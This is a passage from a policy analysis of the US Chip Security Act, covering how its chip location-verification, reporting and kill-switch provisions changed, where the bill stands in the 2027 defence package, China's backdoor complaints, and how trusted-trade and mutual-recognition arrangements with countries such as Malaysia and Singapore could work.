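Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with this. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives already had the longer deadline and a list of mechanisms, and the chip industry's trade groups sent their letter of objection that month. Huizenga said the committee version had benefited from "industry feedback" and the administration's technical help (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

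Under the May wording, an exporter whose chips stopped replying could argue that it had no credible information about where they were. The committee version strengthened the bill by making the missing reply itself reportable, once the exporter had had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Without that grace period, BIS would receive a report for every innocent failure.

The June version then weakened the reporting duty. In March, the bill required Commerce's final rule to include a reporting requirement, but the June version says the rule "may include" one. It also leaves Commerce to decide who must report, whereas the original bill put the duty on holders of export licences. If the final law keeps this wording, Commerce could require a check on every chip without requiring anyone to tell BIS when a check fails.

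### The clause on kill switches

The May 2025 bill asked Commerce to study ways to verify what a chip was computing and ways to change how smuggled chips work, which gave anyone worried about remote shutdown reason to object. The June version drops both items and states that nothing in the Act may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism, or anything else that hinders a chip's functions or seriously weakens its cybersecurity. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

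The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill's protection against kill switches when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Under the relevant clause, the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, and the next few lines preserve Commerce's other enforcement powers. A future administration could try to require a kill switch under the general export control law. Congress could prevent this by writing that Commerce "may not require" one.

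The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But the June version lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand that information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. Supporters would do better to defend such a record than to tell foreign buyers that Commerce can't keep one.

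### The arguments over discretion

The best argument for the Act's loose wording is that methods and risks will change. A law that required one kind of timed signal could not cover a laboratory that keeps its computers offline, and Congress might take years to amend it after engineers found a better method. Looser wording lets Commerce begin with timed replies and audits, study how smugglers get around them, and tighten the rules.

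The trade groups demand that engineers first validate location checks "at a global deployment scale", but as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, nobody can do that before deploying them.

Some opponents compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The comparison fits timed replies poorly, because they reveal nothing about the data on the chip. It would fit better if Commerce used its discretion to demand deeper access.

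Critics who want a tougher law object to the same discretion because Commerce could give plenty of warning before "periodic" audits, accept written statements from most large companies, and decline to keep a registry. Rehman argues that the registry, at least, should be compulsory. She also points out that the dates are only deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a first report by 29 July 2027, propose rules by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, when a chip bought in 2027 could be near the end of its useful life.

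Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only after concluding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export powers cannot deal with the supply of untracked foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before any waiver. These conditions make the waiver harder to abuse than Commerce's power to choose the mechanism, which requires no such analysis.

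Congress could make reporting and the registry compulsory and require some unannounced audits. These changes would answer the toughest critics without writing a specific technology into law.

### Where the bill stands

Huizenga first tried to attach the Act to the previous year's defence bill through a draft amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), but the final law left it out. He has had more success this year. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures. Faisal reports that this was the last approval they needed.

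House Republicans released the text of a defence bill, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of becoming law.

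Two other bills are in the same package:

| Bill | What it controls | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Which chips may go to China, and who may use chips remotely | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | What happens to chips after export | Location checks, audits or inventories |
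| MATCH Act | Machines for making advanced chips | Allies get 150 days to align their controls; suppliers need US permission to service restricted machines in China |

MATCH stands for "Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The bill originally banned the servicing outright, but negotiators softened it.

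The three bills would affect one another. A firm ban on Blackwell sales would probably raise the price of smuggled Blackwells in China, which would make tracking more necessary. The MATCH Act would put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington also wants their cooperation on tracking.

The AI Overwatch Act as first introduced also came closer to trusted trade than the Chip Security Act does, because it proposed a licence exemption for "trusted" American companies that export chips to allied and neutral countries. If that exemption stays in the final law, it will be a real benefit, but only for American firms.

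### A duty without a reward

The Chip Security Act does not itself give any exporter a faster licence, but its supporters mostly expect easier exports to follow. Cotton said that with better security "we can continue to expand access to U.S. technology" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips.

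The June version addresses this hope only by requiring Commerce to include in a report to Congress "any recommendations" for allowing protected chips into more countries. Commerce might make none, and Congress could ignore any it made. Even if Congress accepted them, the benefit would depend on the chip and the country, not on how careful the exporter was.

The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to refuse more licences under the committee version. It assumes BIS would need ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 each, to write the rules, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The BIS budget request implies about twice that cost per post, so the estimate may be low.

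To turn the duty into a bargain, BIS would have to write a further rule, which it could do under its existing power to create exceptions to licence requirements. The rule would need to settle five things:

- **Membership:** which exporters qualify as verified, and who checks them.
- **Benefit:** a licence decision by a fixed date, or no licence for shipments to approved buyers.
- **Evidence:** which mechanism earns which benefit. A timed reply and a site visit should count for more than a written statement.
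- **Reporting:** protection from penalties for an exporter that promptly reports a customer's diversion.
- **Withdrawal:** the grounds on which BIS may suspend a member, with a right of appeal.

BIS should be careful about setting the standard as a percentage. If an exporter could keep its status by accounting for 99 percent of its chips, a designer that exports 400,000 a year could lose 4,000 without consequence. The rule should also require an explanation for any group of chips that goes missing together.

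### China's complaint about back doors

China, whose supply of chips the Act is meant to cut, was the first country to react publicly. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which the US government had just allowed the company to sell in China again. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

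Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control. A few days later David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in a post: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that a built-in off switch would help hackers, but distinguished it from software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. That distinction allowed for Fleet Intelligence, a software product that Nvidia released the next year. The distinction is less clear now that Nvidia requires some foreign customers to run Fleet Intelligence.

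In July 2026 China also objected to the legislation. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington said China rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China gains from smuggling, so its objections are weak evidence that tracking is dangerous. The objections could still reduce exporters' sales, because Beijing can discourage its companies from buying a chip even if its objections are unfounded. They may also influence buyers in other countries who can't inspect the firmware. Nvidia could reassure those buyers by publishing the code that responds to location requests and letting outside experts test it.

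The Act also raises a problem for chips that Washington allows China to buy. An H200 licensed for a data centre in Shanghai would be a covered export and so would need a mechanism, even though it would already be in a country under a US arms embargo. To be useful, the mechanism would have to show that the chip was still in Shanghai with its approved owner, rather than that it was outside China. An American auditor could confirm this only with Beijing's cooperation.

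### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 requires traders to notify officials at least 30 days before moving advanced chips. A smuggler hiding servers in a shipment of tea won't apply for a permit, but moving the chips without one is an offence under Malaysian law, so Malaysian police can investigate without an American indictment. If the Johor data centre's chips stopped responding, officials could check at once whether anyone had applied to export them.

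In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors used fraud laws to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would ultimately receive the equipment. The government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about $390 million.

Singapore's government says it has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it does not tolerate companies that use Singapore to evade them by deception. The prosecutors therefore built their case on an alleged lie to a supplier. A tracking programme would give Singapore's police much more to enforce if verified exporters made each buyer sign a precise statement about the final owner and address, rather than a vague promise to obey American law.

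Malaysia's and Singapore's efforts did not keep them off the November 2026 licensing list. The rule is open for public comment for 60 days, until 18 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Both countries could use that time to ask what a country would have to do to get off the list. Without a clear answer, they can't be sure that stricter enforcement would benefit them.

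### Why the host country has to agree

American export law still applies to a chip in Johor, but international law generally bars one country's officials from enforcing its laws on another's territory without permission. A BIS officer who visits a Malaysian data centre can't force entry, seize a server or make staff answer questions. Even if the owner invites the officer in, the Malaysian government can object to the inspection.

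A private auditor has more freedom, because a sales contract can give it the right to enter. But the contract can't override local law. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. Other countries restrict the export of personal data, such as staff logs and the names of cloud customers.

A programme can reduce these conflicts by sending less information abroad. A landmark server in Singapore needs only a chip's number and signed reply. Customer records could stay in Malaysia, where a local auditor would examine them and send BIS the result. The June version requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data privacy or localisation laws, and to be flexible where necessary.

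The United States can also penalise companies whose governments block checks. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented an end-use check for 60 days, it would start placing the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade harder. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry soon began to cooperate with more checks, and that December BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

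Pressure worked in that case because Chinese companies wanted American goods, but it won permission only for particular visits. A tracking programme needs host governments to cooperate every week for years, and they are more likely to do so if their own companies benefit.

### Two possible fast lanes

The US government already has two programmes that could provide the benefit. One is Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other goods for AI. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. The coalition's Silicon Highway project would open its customs Fast Lane to shippers whose signed logs and x-ray images passed checks.

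The State Department chose Panama for the pilot partly because Panama's government was interested, the official in charge told Bloomberg (PYMNTS). Starting with a willing host is sensible, but the project speeds up goods at a port, and chip exporters wait mainly for licences. To support trusted trade, the State Department would have to pass each shipment's log to the chip registry, and BIS would have to count a clean record towards faster licensing.

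The other is the American AI export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can then help the selected groups with loans and diplomacy. The Commerce Department is setting up a centre to serve as the "primary national gateway" for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

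The president's order requires companies to obey existing export controls, but it sets no separate test of where the chips stay. Each proposal must identify who will build, own and run the data centre, so officials would have several of the registry's entries before the first shipment. Commerce runs both this programme and BIS, so it could require selected groups to use timed checks and accept unannounced audits, and in return promise them a licence decision by a fixed date. That would be a convenient first test of trusted trade, provided smaller exporters could later join on the same terms.

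### What mutual recognition would need

Conklin hopes that the United States and its allies will harmonise their controls. Mutual recognition is a more modest step, in which each government accepts the other's assessment of a firm. Without it, the Taiwanese builder, Singapore distributor and Malaysian data centre in the Johor example might each have to satisfy their own government and then BIS.

Customs services have done this for years. Taiwan and Singapore both have agreements with the United States under which each side gives the other's trusted traders lighter treatment. Before signing such an agreement, officials normally compare their admission rules, watch each other inspect firms, and arrange to exchange membership numbers. Chips would need more, because the evidence has to continue after delivery:

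- **Equivalent admission tests:** each government checks ultimate owners, resellers and shipment records to the same standard.
- **One identity for each chip:** both registries use the number that the chip can prove is its own.
- **Repeated audits:** each side repeats a fifth of the other's site visits without warning the auditor.
- **Quick warnings:** if one government suspends a firm, the other learns within a day and holds its deliveries.
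- **Limits on data:** neither side uses the records for trade negotiations or passes them to competitors.

The repeated audits matter because smugglers would apply wherever admission was easiest. If the second inspector kept finding that chips the first had reported as present were missing, BIS could stop accepting that country's verdicts without expelling every firm there.

Governments also disagree about who may buy the chips. Malaysia trades heavily with China and is unlikely to declare Chinese companies unfit to own American technology, but it wouldn't have to. A Malaysian auditor could certify which chips are in a building and who owns the building, and BIS would decide whether American rules allow that owner to have the chips. The two governments would need to agree only on the facts, and Malaysia could defend this arrangement at home more easily than an agreement to enforce American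 policy.

In return, a partner government would probably want its verified data centres to receive chips without a licence, as American-owned ones in the same country already can. It would also want that promise to last longer than the South Korean chipmakers' status in China did. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so an agreement signed only by BIS would offer limited protection. A five-year agreement backed by every department that can change the rules would give a foreign government better reason to let the inspectors in.
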